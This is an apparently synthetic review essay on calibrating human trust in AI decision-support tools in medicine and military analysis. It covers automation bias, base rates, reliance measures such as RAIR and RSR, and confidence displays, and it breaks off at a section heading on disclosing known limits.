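# Calibrating Human Trust in AI in High-Stakes Settings: Principles That Medicine, the Military and Other Fields Might Share

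## What trust in a machine means and why it can be misplaced

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to how well the machine performs. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, where researchers first developed it for autopilots, ships and industrial plants. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because doctors, intelligence analysts and pilots now take advice from AI software. A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or classifies while a person keeps the formal decision. Users who trust such a system too much will act on its mistakes, while those who trust it too little will reject good advice, which can do just as much damage.

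In one invented case, an emergency doctor is examining a thirty-four-year-old woman with chest pain. A program that estimates cardiac risk puts the chance of a heart attack at 2% and recommends discharge. The doctor has used the program for a year and thinks highly of it, but hospital rules require a second blood test, so the patient stays. In another invented case, an intelligence analyst has twenty minutes to report on four hundred aerial photographs. A program labels the vehicles in one of them as missile launchers. The analyst has seen the program mistake fuel trucks for launchers and has little faith in it. But nobody can look closely at four hundred photographs in twenty minutes, so the analyst puts the label in the report.

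The doctor trusts the program but does not act on its recommendation, while the analyst acts on a program's output despite distrusting it. Neither their trust nor their actions show whether the programs work well. If the developers of the cardiac program had tested it almost entirely on patients over fifty, nobody would know how well it performs for a woman of thirty-four, even if the doctor had had a good year with it.

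### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. This definition follows Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in automation*, whose wording many later papers repeat. Wisniewski et al. note that trust is not a relevant attitude when a system is certain to help. Reliance is a behaviour. A person relies on a system when they go along with its output, whatever they feel about it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and means how well it performs the task under stated conditions.

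Lee and See separated attitude from behaviour using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is one of the attitudes, so it doesn't always lead to use. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, independently of trust. In the analyst's case, workload overrode distrust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same point about AI advice, noting that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly.

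Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. How favorably people speak of a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately, yet *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found that 41 of the 57 health-care studies that measured trust did so by asking people.

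Writers on medical AI also often confuse trust with trustworthiness. *Between map and maze* (2026) reviewed 82 works, 30 of which describe trust in terms of the system's own attributes, such as reliability or transparency. That usage obscures the fact that doctors can ignore an excellent system or faithfully follow a poor one.

### How the idea of calibration developed

Lisanne Bainbridge's essay "Ironies of Automation" (1983) described a mismatch between what people expect of automated systems and what the systems can do, though it did not use the phrase "trust in automation". *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first study centred on such trust to 1987, when Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how operators come to trust decision aids and how to calibrate their use of them. Calibrating an instrument means adjusting it until its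 readings match the quantity it measures. Muir applied the word to a person's trust, which should match the machine's competence. She advised making a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, giving users realistic expectations of it, leaving them real authority over the division of work, and identifying the particular beliefs that made their trust too high or too low.

Later experiments suggested that trust would not become calibrated on its own. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation*, had operators supervise a simulated plant and rate their trust in its automation. Their ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function also spread to another function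 of the same component. With a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. The operators therefore responded to evidence but weighed some of it badly.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) examined what people do with automation rather than their attitudes toward it, and distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily turning automation on or off, misuse means relying on it too much, and disuse means neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine does not. Because abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, these problems are not always the operator's fault.

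They also attribute disuse to design. People commonly stop heeding alarms that sound falsely, and designers often cause false alarms by ignoring the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases examined. Suppose an alarm sounds for 95% of people who have a condition and for 5% of people who don't, and that one person in a thousand has it. Among 100,000 people, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 who are ill and for 4,995 of the 99,900 who are well, so about one alarm in 54 is genuine. A nurse who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will miss the 95 sick people it detects. Wong and colleagues describe much the same pattern with medication warnings in hospitals, which come so often, and with so little to distinguish the serious ones, that clinicians override many of them.

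In 2004, Lee and See combined these ideas to explain failures caused by too much trust in automation and by too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. By contrast, some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

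Lee and See plotted a person's trust against the automation's capability. On the diagonal, trust matches capability and is calibrated. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Being near the diagonal on average is not enough, so they added two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; someone whose trust barely differs between a mediocre system and an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An analyst with high specificity might trust a program to find vehicles but not to identify their type, and trust it less when there is snow on the ground. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay users of medical AI, also includes specificity in its definition, which says that judgments of trust should track what the system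 can do under the conditions its users actually meet.

Specificity matters more for decision support than for self-driving cars. The user of a self-driving car mostly decides whether to trust the system as a whole, but decision support requires a new judgment each time (*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, 2026). A doctor who is right to trust a program in general can still be wrong to follow it for a particular patient.

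### Three grounds for trust

Lee and See sorted the information people can use to decide whether to trust automation into three categories, which Lee and Neville Moray had identified earlier. Performance is what the automation does, including its past and present record, its reliability and its ability to get the user's task done. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether they intended it for the present use.

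The emergency doctor's good year with the cardiac program is evidence about performance. Knowing that the program combines the heart tracing, the blood result and the patient's age is evidence about process, and knowing that its developers had older patients in mind is evidence about purpose. In this case, only the evidence about purpose would have made the doctor hesitate. Wong and colleagues apply the scheme to health care, but for them purpose also covers whether a system puts the interests of patients and staff first and whether it communicates uncertainty honestly.

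People use one ground for trust to infer another. They watch a system perform and guess how it works, or learn what it is for and guess how well it will perform. Lee and See drew on studies of trust between people to argue that trust resting on several grounds tends to be stable, while trust resting on a single one is volatile. This is a problem for current AI because the path from input to output in many models is opaque even to specialists. Users know little about how such a system works and have to rely on its performance, which they see only in the cases they happen to encounter.

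Those cases can be misleading because AI capabilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged" because, early in 2026, leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggled with some tasks that look simpler, such as counting the objects in an image. A human colleague's success on a hard case is decent evidence of competence on an easy one, but the same inference is unsafe with these systems. Their weaknesses also change as developers release new versions, and *When is AI "just another innovation"?* (2026) argues that users of adaptive or generative systems must therefore recalibrate their trust periodically.

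### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when a doctor sends home a patient with a heart attack because a program recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software did not mark.

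In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka tested for both in a simulated cockpit. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also had to respond to a hundred events, either by reporting their position at points on a map or by reacting when a gauge entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by checking them. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the students who worked without an aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

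The students' own estimates suggest undertrust rather than overtrust, since they put the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. Skitka asked only at the end of the session, so the low figure may partly reflect errors they had noticed by then. Even so, they had deferred to the aid over instruments they knew to be perfect. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the hundred events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, with no lives at stake, and the size of these effects may be quite different on a ward or a flight deck. The experiment does establish that a decision aid can improve overall results while creating errors that people would rarely make without it.

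Complacency is a related failure, in which a person monitors automation too little. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, which describes Skitka's students and their joysticks fairly well. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause. A radiologist who looks first at the regions the software has marked may run out of time before reaching an unmarked one. This can happen without the radiologist trusting the software too much, in which case advice to be more sceptical would not help much.

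The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting algorithmic advice despite evidence that it is better than the alternative. One trigger is seeing an AI make a mistake, after which trust can drop sharply, according to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026). This fits what Muir and Moray saw in their simulated plant thirty years earlier. Because the definition requires evidence that the advice is better, the nurse who ignores an alarm that is wrong 53 times in 54 is not averse to algorithms, and would probably trust a better alarm.

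### High-stakes settings and three proposed principles

*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* singles out work in which failure can be catastrophic in lives, money or both. Severity is one feature of a high-stakes setting, and it is worse when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can learn by trial and error from a missile strike on the wrong convoy. Another feature is limited time, since a person under pressure cannot always check a recommendation, even one that is easy to check in principle. Some output is hard to check however much time the person has. The analyst could compare the supposed launchers with a sharper photograph, but would have to wait until next week to check a forecast of where they will be then.

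The harm also often falls on someone other than the user. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* gives the examples of a patient's misdiagnosis and an innocent person's conviction. Such cases don't quite fit the definition of trust, which assumes that the person who trusts is the one at risk. A doctor risks a lawsuit, a career and a bad conscience, but the patient may die, and may never have known that a program was involved in the decision. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an expert panel concluded that because lives may be at risk, health care should promote only warranted trust, meaning trust with good grounds. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* reports that people are less likely to rely on AI when the stakes are high, because they perceive more risk, so a dangerous setting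 can produce underreliance as well as overreliance.

Three principles recur in proposals for getting trust right in such settings. Matching trust to capability means trusting a system as far as it performs well on the given task and under the given conditions, and no further. Staged exposure means widening a person's experience of a system, or the system's authority, in steps, with a test before each one. Objective feedback means using a source independent of both the system and its user to check whether the advice was right, and telling the people who rely on the system what the check found.

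## Matching trust to what the system can do

To match trust to capability, we need to measure both on the same scale. For advice that is either right or wrong, that scale can be probability. A person's confidence in a recommendation should equal the chance that such a recommendation is right under the conditions at hand. Suppose a program that labels vehicles in aerial photographs is right 95% of the time over clear ground and 70% over snow. An analyst whose trust matched the program's capability would be 95% sure of a label over clear ground and 70% sure of one over snow.

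If four in five photographs show clear ground, the program's average accuracy is 90%. An analyst who is 90% sure of every label is calibrated on average but has no resolution, because their trust doesn't change with the program's accuracy. A colleague who is 75% sure over clear ground and 50% sure over snow trusts the program twenty points too little in both cases, but correctly judges how much its accuracy differs between them. A supervisor could correct the colleague by explaining that the program is better than it seems, but that wouldn't help the analyst, who needs to learn which labels to check.

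In Lee and See's terms, trust has functional specificity if it differs between a system's functions, and temporal specificity if it follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, whether a fault or a change in the situation causes them. In several experiments they reviewed, some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while other people's changed rather little. General wariness doesn't appear to help. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

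How closely people can match their trust to what the system can do also depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow a system that beats the person on average and never follow one that doesn't. Judging case by case helps only when errors are systematic, as with the program that does badly over snow.

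### One accuracy, two base rates

An average accuracy would be too coarse a thing to match even if the system's ability never varied. Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it flags 90% of the cases that have a condition and correctly leaves unflagged 90% of the cases that don't. Its accuracy is 90% at any base rate. The chance that a flag is right, however, depends heavily on the base rate:

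chance that a flag is right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

For 10,000 cases, the formula works out as follows.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, condition present | 90 | 4,500 |
| Flagged, condition absent | 990 | 500 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 8.3% | 90% |
| Chance that an unflagged case has the condition | 0.1% | 10% |

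Many people, including physicians, get this wrong. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that when physicians are asked for the chance that a positive test is right, they sometimes give the test's sensitivity instead. Doctors who make this mistake about an AI tool will trust its flags far too much, even if they know how accurate the tool is.

Knowing the chance that a flag is right still doesn't settle what to do about it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the condition is present, and count correct decisions as costless. Acting then costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and not acting costs p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

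p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose, for illustration, that missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests. The threshold for acting is then 1/51, or about 2%, so the doctor should act on the 8.3% flag even though it is probably false. If striking the wrong target is 20 times as bad as letting a real one go, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%, and a commander should hold fire even on the 90% flag.

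People will disagree about how bad each error is, but the conclusions hold across a wide range of views. Recalling the patient is justified if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm, and holding fire is justified if a wrongful strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed target. The commander may also be able to look again before deciding. If a second tool of the same quality also flagged the target, and its errors were independent of the first tool's, the probability that the flag is correct would rise from 90% to 98.8%. Two tools trained on similar images would probably share many errors, so the real gain could be much smaller.

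A doctor has to decide separately how far to trust an all-clear. If 1% of a clinic's patients have cancer, an unflagged patient has a 0.1% chance of having it and can go home. If half the patients have cancer, an unflagged patient still has a 10% chance, and the doctor should order more tests for everyone, assuming the consequences of a missed cancer and of further testing are the same in both clinics. The tool would be equally accurate in the second clinic, but its result wouldn't change the decision.

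### Asking people and watching them

Researchers who want to know whether trust matches capability can ask people or observe what they do. The direct approach would be to have users estimate how likely each recommendation is to be right, then check whether those rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. Forecasters assess weather predictions this way, but the method seems to be rare in research on AI advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six empirical studies and found no formal calibration analysis in any of them. Most researchers instead use a questionnaire with general statements such as "I think I can trust the AI".

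Answers to such questionnaires predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was .425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in how often people followed the advice unexplained. Ratings and behaviour can also change by different amounts. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Fike and colleagues reviewed, people's reliance fell less than their trust ratings after the AI made errors. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to an AI's advice, people accepted more of the correct advice, but average trust stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. A survey of trust alone would have overstated the change in behaviour in Klingbeil's experiment and missed it in Schemmer's.

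### Counting right and wrong advice

Behavioural measures start with how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. For example, a doctor might give a yes-or-no answer for each of 200 scans, then see a program's advice and have the chance to change the answer.

| Doctor's initial answer | Program's advice | Scans | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 |
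| Wrong | Right | 40 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The program gave right advice on 170 scans, and the doctor's final answer agreed with it on 146 of them, or 86%. That looks like healthy reliance. But on 130 of those scans the doctor had already reached the right answer, so the agreement reveals nothing about the doctor's response to advice. For this reason Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

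relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong initial answers that the person corrected after right advice / all wrong initial answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right initial answers that the person kept despite wrong advice / all right initial answers that met wrong advice

The doctor's RAIR is 16/40, or 0.40, and the RSR is 15/20, or 0.75. Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on both. The doctor resists bad advice fairly well but doesn't follow more than half of the good advice that could have helped.

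Neither ratio means much without the other, because a person can raise RAIR simply by deferring more, which lowers RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reported such a trade-off. Explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR than explanations that only highlighted features of the case, but to lower RSR than no explanation.

Reading the two ratios together can also change the interpretation of a result. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and gave them advice selected to be right exactly half the time. Without explanations, the average RAIR was 29.6% and the average RSR 71.9%. This means people gave up a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time, and a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Someone who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have scored about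 the same. These averages therefore give little evidence that people could tell good advice from bad, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The participants were reluctant to change their minds, which was reasonable because they were right 55.5% of the time on their own and the advice only 50%.

Any score that pools right and wrong advice has a similar weakness, because if most of the advice is right, anything that makes people more compliant will improve the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

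The ratios also give the clearest evidence that average accuracy is too coarse a guide to trust. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 lay people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using advice from two AI models. They had trained one model on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data in which dengue was heavily overrepresented. From each model they picked 30 right and 30 wrong predictions, so that both appeared to be right half the time. When the advice was right, participants corrected a wrong answer on average 55% of the time with the balanced model (RAIR .55) but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one (RAIR .12). When the advice was wrong, they abandoned a right answer on average 42% of the time with the balanced model (RSR .58) and 25% of the time with the unbalanced one (RSR .75).

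The likely reason is that participants noticed the unbalanced model kept recommending dengue and stopped following its advice, even when it was right. But the model still influenced them. As the trials went on, they became more likely to answer "dengue" before seeing any advice, although the researchers had told them the disease was very rare in Europe. The sample was small and the patients were synthetic, so the exact figures may not carry over to a clinic. Still, reliance varied greatly between two models that had the same visible accuracy and differed only in where their errors fell.

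### Relying too often and relying in the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. This definition treats every acceptance of wrong advice as the same mistake, even though the causes can differ and need different remedies. A person may have overestimated how often the AI is right, or may have known its accuracy but failed to recognize that it was wrong in this case. The definition also ignores how much was at stake in choosing between the AI's opinion and the person's own.

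In the cancer example, a doctor who recalls every patient flagged as having an 8.3% chance of cancer accepts wrong advice eleven times out of twelve. This is the best policy available given the harms assumed above for each kind of error, even though it would count as severe overreliance if we only tallied the wrong advice accepted.

Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance by its effect on the payoff, which can be accuracy or any other score that gives errors different weights. Their measure uses five quantities:

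- The reliance level, γ, is the probability that the person follows the AI when the two disagree.
- The baseline, R₀, is the better of the payoffs that the person and the AI would achieve alone.
- The benchmark, R, is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees both opinions and the case itself, and chooses between the opinions as well as that information allows.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the payoff of the same ideal decision-maker when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
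- The behavioural payoff, B, is what the real person achieved.

The most that anyone could gain from combining the two opinions is Δ = R − R₀. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Working alone, the doctor with 200 scans was right on 75% of them and the program on 85%, so R₀ is 85%. An ideal decision-maker who always knew whether to believe the doctor or the program would be right on 95%, missing only the ten scans that both got wrong. The doctor and the program disagreed on 60 scans, and the doctor followed the program on 21 of them, so γ is 35%. The ideal decision-maker would have followed it on 40, or 67%. If the ideal decision-maker could follow the program only 21 times, they would be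 right on 85.5% of the scans. The doctor's final decisions were right on 80.5%. With Δ equal to 10 points, the reliance loss is 0.95 and the discrimination loss is 0.5. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the doctor did worse than the program alone.

This doctor's main problem is relying on the program too seldom, so hearing that it is good would probably help. The benchmark is generous because it assumes the scans hold enough information to settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues used the same kind of upper bound, then confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

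They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Nearly all the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it more often than was ideal, which Bansal and colleagues had suspected was why explanations failed to improve results, but the reliance loss was very small. Advice to be more sceptical would barely have improved their results. They needed help seeing which recommendations were likely to be wrong, and confidence displays and explanations are the usual attempts to provide it.

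Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a simpler measure, which is the total reward lost over a series of decisions:

trust calibration distance = total reward from the best possible decisions − total reward from the decisions actually made

With one point for each correct answer, the doctor's distance is 200 − 161, or 39. The distance is easy to compute and can give more weight to serious errors. However, ten of the 39 points were lost on scans that both the doctor and the program misread, so the doctor could not have gained them by choosing between the two opinions. Henrique and Santos also treat reliance as a stand-in for trust, which doesn't distinguish an analyst who accepts a label for lack of time from one who believes it.

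All of these behavioural measures require a known right answer, and RAIR, RSR and Guo's losses also require the person to answer before seeing the advice. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide on their own first. Staff on a busy ward may not have time to do that, and a patient summary written by a language model may have no single right answer to compare it with. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, so studies using these measures provide much less evidence about how experts rely on AI.

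### When capability shifts

A match between trust and ability holds only for the tasks, conditions and version of the system on which it was established. The unbalanced model in the dengue experiment was 95.0% accurate on its own training data, which consisted mostly of dengue cases, but 73.2% accurate on test data with a more even mix. A user who had heard only the higher figure would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the more even mix. General-purpose AI performs even more unevenly, and an update can improve one function while damaging another, so a year of good experience with a system may not predict how it will perform after an update. Users can relearn a failure rate from experience, but they need a great many cases if failures are rare.

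A system may also perform below its full ability. Trust should be based on how well it performs on the user's own work, which a test of its best performance can overstate.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Even when a person's trust is well calibrated, the person and the AI together may not do better than either alone. The person may know exactly how often the AI is right under given conditions and still be unable to pick out its mistakes.

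The counts in the doctor's table give the exact condition. Relative to the program alone, the pair gains a correct answer whenever the doctor rejects wrong advice in favour of a right answer, and loses one whenever the doctor rejects right advice. So the pair beats the program only if

RSR × (cases where only the person is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI is right)

The doctor corrected the program on 15 scans and wrongly overruled it on 24, so the pair got nine fewer scans right than the program alone, though still eleven more than the doctor alone. The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If a better program were right in 57 of the 60 disagreements, a doctor who caught all three of its mistakes but rejected as few as four correct recommendations would make the pair less accurate than the program alone. This count treats all errors alike, however. If one of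 the three mistakes would have killed a patient and the four rejections led only to extra tests, the doctor would still be worth having.

Experiments up to 2023 mostly fit this picture. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, the kind that decision support is meant to help with. Combinations did better in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content, according to MIT Sloan, where the research took place. Despite the average loss, people in Bansal's LSAT experiment beat both their own unaided score and the AI's, although Guo and colleagues calculated that they captured only a small part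 of the possible gain.

Those experiments used systems that are now several generations old. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, November 2026) reports about 700 simulated runs in which a current model completed work tasks without human help. Many familiar ways of making a task hard no longer stopped the model. On tasks like these a person has little to add, and every override risks making the result worse. But the paper also describes test questions designed to require a human contribution, and only one of 155 simulated candidates who simply copied the AI's output reached the passing standard. So whether a person adds anything still depends on the task.

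How much to trust a system also depends on the person using it. Peh and colleagues cite Riedl and Weidmann, who found that a person's ability with AI is a separate trait from their ability alone, and Chang and colleagues, who showed that an AI's accuracy does not by itself predict the accuracy of someone working with it. A hospital therefore can't tell how well its doctors and its program will perform together from how well each performs alone, and has to test them together on the same cases.

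## Helping people judge a single recommendation

A doctor who knows how often a program is right must still decide whether it is right about a particular patient. To help, designers have tried stating the program's overall accuracy, showing how confident it is in each recommendation, explaining its answer, disclosing its known weaknesses, reporting how well it did on similar past cases, and holding back its advice until the doctor has made a diagnosis. All of these methods should make it easier to tell right advice from wrong, but some mainly make people follow more of both.

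### Overall accuracy and similar cases

Telling people a program's overall accuracy should keep them from trusting it far too much or too little. But the figure is the same for every case, so it can't show which recommendations are likely to be wrong. Accuracy on similar past cases should be more useful, because it varies with the case and is a simple track record.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared these displays with confidence scores. In an online study, 272 American adults read a few facts about a person, such as age, type of job and weekly hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases they judged forty more, for $4 and a bonus of up to $4, and learned after each one whether they had been right. One group of participants worked alone, and four groups had help from an AI that was right on 80% of the cases.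 To measure the AI's accuracy on similar cases, the researchers trained a simpler model on its mistakes. That model sorted people into groups with similar traits, and the display showed the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly.

The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a low confidence score and low similar-case accuracy, and half with misleadingly high figures. The last three columns of the table show the odds of following the AI relative to the odds among people who saw only its prediction, so 2.0 means the odds doubled.

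| What people saw | Correct decisions | Odds when AI was right | Odds when AI was wrong, low figures | Odds when AI was wrong, high figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4* | 1.3* |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and similar-case accuracy | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

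*Not statistically distinguishable from 1.0.

Hearing the AI's overall accuracy made people somewhat more willing to follow it, apparently whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were not significantly better than those of people working alone. Seeing the AI's confidence score or its accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, but by fewer than two cases in forty. Both figures made people follow right advice more often. Compared with seeing no figure, people followed wrong advice less often when the figures were low but more often when they were high.

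Wang and four co-authors, three of whom had helped run this experiment, drew lessons from it for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). They report that similar-case accuracy was especially valuable when the AI was confidently wrong, but the 2025 results support a weaker claim. In those cases, people followed wrong advice somewhat less with similar-case accuracy than with a confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a prediction shown on its own misled fewer people than either. They also suggest that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation, since participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI. But all the groups saw the same number of cases and got the same feedback, so exposure alone can't explain why two of them did better.

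The result may not apply to physicians. Behzad and colleagues chose income prediction partly because it needs no expert knowledge, whereas a physician can check advice against years of training and other information about the patient. Physicians also rarely learn within seconds whether they were right, and their mistakes can harm patients, whereas participants stood to lose only part of a $4 bonus. Hospitals would need to test the display on their own staff.

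They would also need enough similar cases. If a program was right on nine of ten, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%. The grouping can also miss whatever causes the errors. The model that Behzad and colleagues used to group people classified the AI's predictions as right or wrong with only 66% accuracy.

### Why a confidence score must be calibrated

A confidence score is a program's estimate of the chance that its recommendation is right. The program calculates this estimate internally, and nothing guarantees that it is accurate. The score is calibrated if about 90% of recommendations with a score of 90% turn out to be right.

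Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gives half of them a score of 95% and the other half 65%. If a doctor working alone would get 75% of each half right, it makes sense for the doctor to follow the program when the score is 95% and ignore it when the score is 65%.

| | Program right, of 500 scored 95% | Program right, of 500 scored 65% | Program alone | Doctor using the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
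| Calibrated scores | 475 | 325 | 800 | 850 |
| Uninformative scores | 400 | 400 | 800 | 775 |

The program is equally accurate in both rows. The doctor gets 50 more scans right than the program does when the scores are calibrated, but when they are uninformative, the same sensible rule leaves the doctor worse off than following every recommendation. Scores also need resolution, since a program that was right 80% of the time and gave every scan a score of 80% would be calibrated but wouldn't help the doctor choose between scans.

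Developers can correct a score by grouping past recommendations with similar scores and counting how many in each group were right. The correction holds only for cases like those counted. For example, if the tool in the previous section's base-rate table were calibrated where half the cases have the condition, it would still score its flags at 90% in a clinic where only 8.3% of those flags are right.

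Armed forces may find calibration particularly hard. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (2020), which calls for military AI that communicates its uncertainty, points out that coalition operations often have to work with limited, low-quality data. This shortage also leaves developers with few past cases for checking the AI's uncertainty scores.

Calibration can also fail to produce a useful score. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), people used an AI to check statements against non-disclosure agreements, and the AI's confidence did not clearly correlate with its accuracy even after calibration. Some participants instead learned that the AI was 93% accurate on statements that matched the agreement and 75% accurate on those that contradicted it. Developers can calculate such figures from an ordinary test. They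 should group the results by the AI's answer, which users can see, rather than by the true answer, which users don't yet know.

Users also have to understand the score. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) reports that people often prefer numerical probabilities because they seem precise, but can find them hard to interpret. *Evaluating the impact of uncertainty visualization on model reliance* (2024) found, in an online experiment on forecasting college admissions, that ordinal displays, which rank uncertainty by level, were more likely to calibrate people's use of a model.

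Shading is another way to show uncertainty. *Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) compared continuous shading with marks that showed only whether uncertainty was present, using AI predictions about Alzheimer's disease. A simple mark is quick to read but makes slight doubt look the same as serious doubt. The participants were 37 lay people and 10 experts, too few experts to show how specialists in general would respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that how finely a display marks uncertainty in a language model's text changes how people check that text.

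### Disclosing known limits

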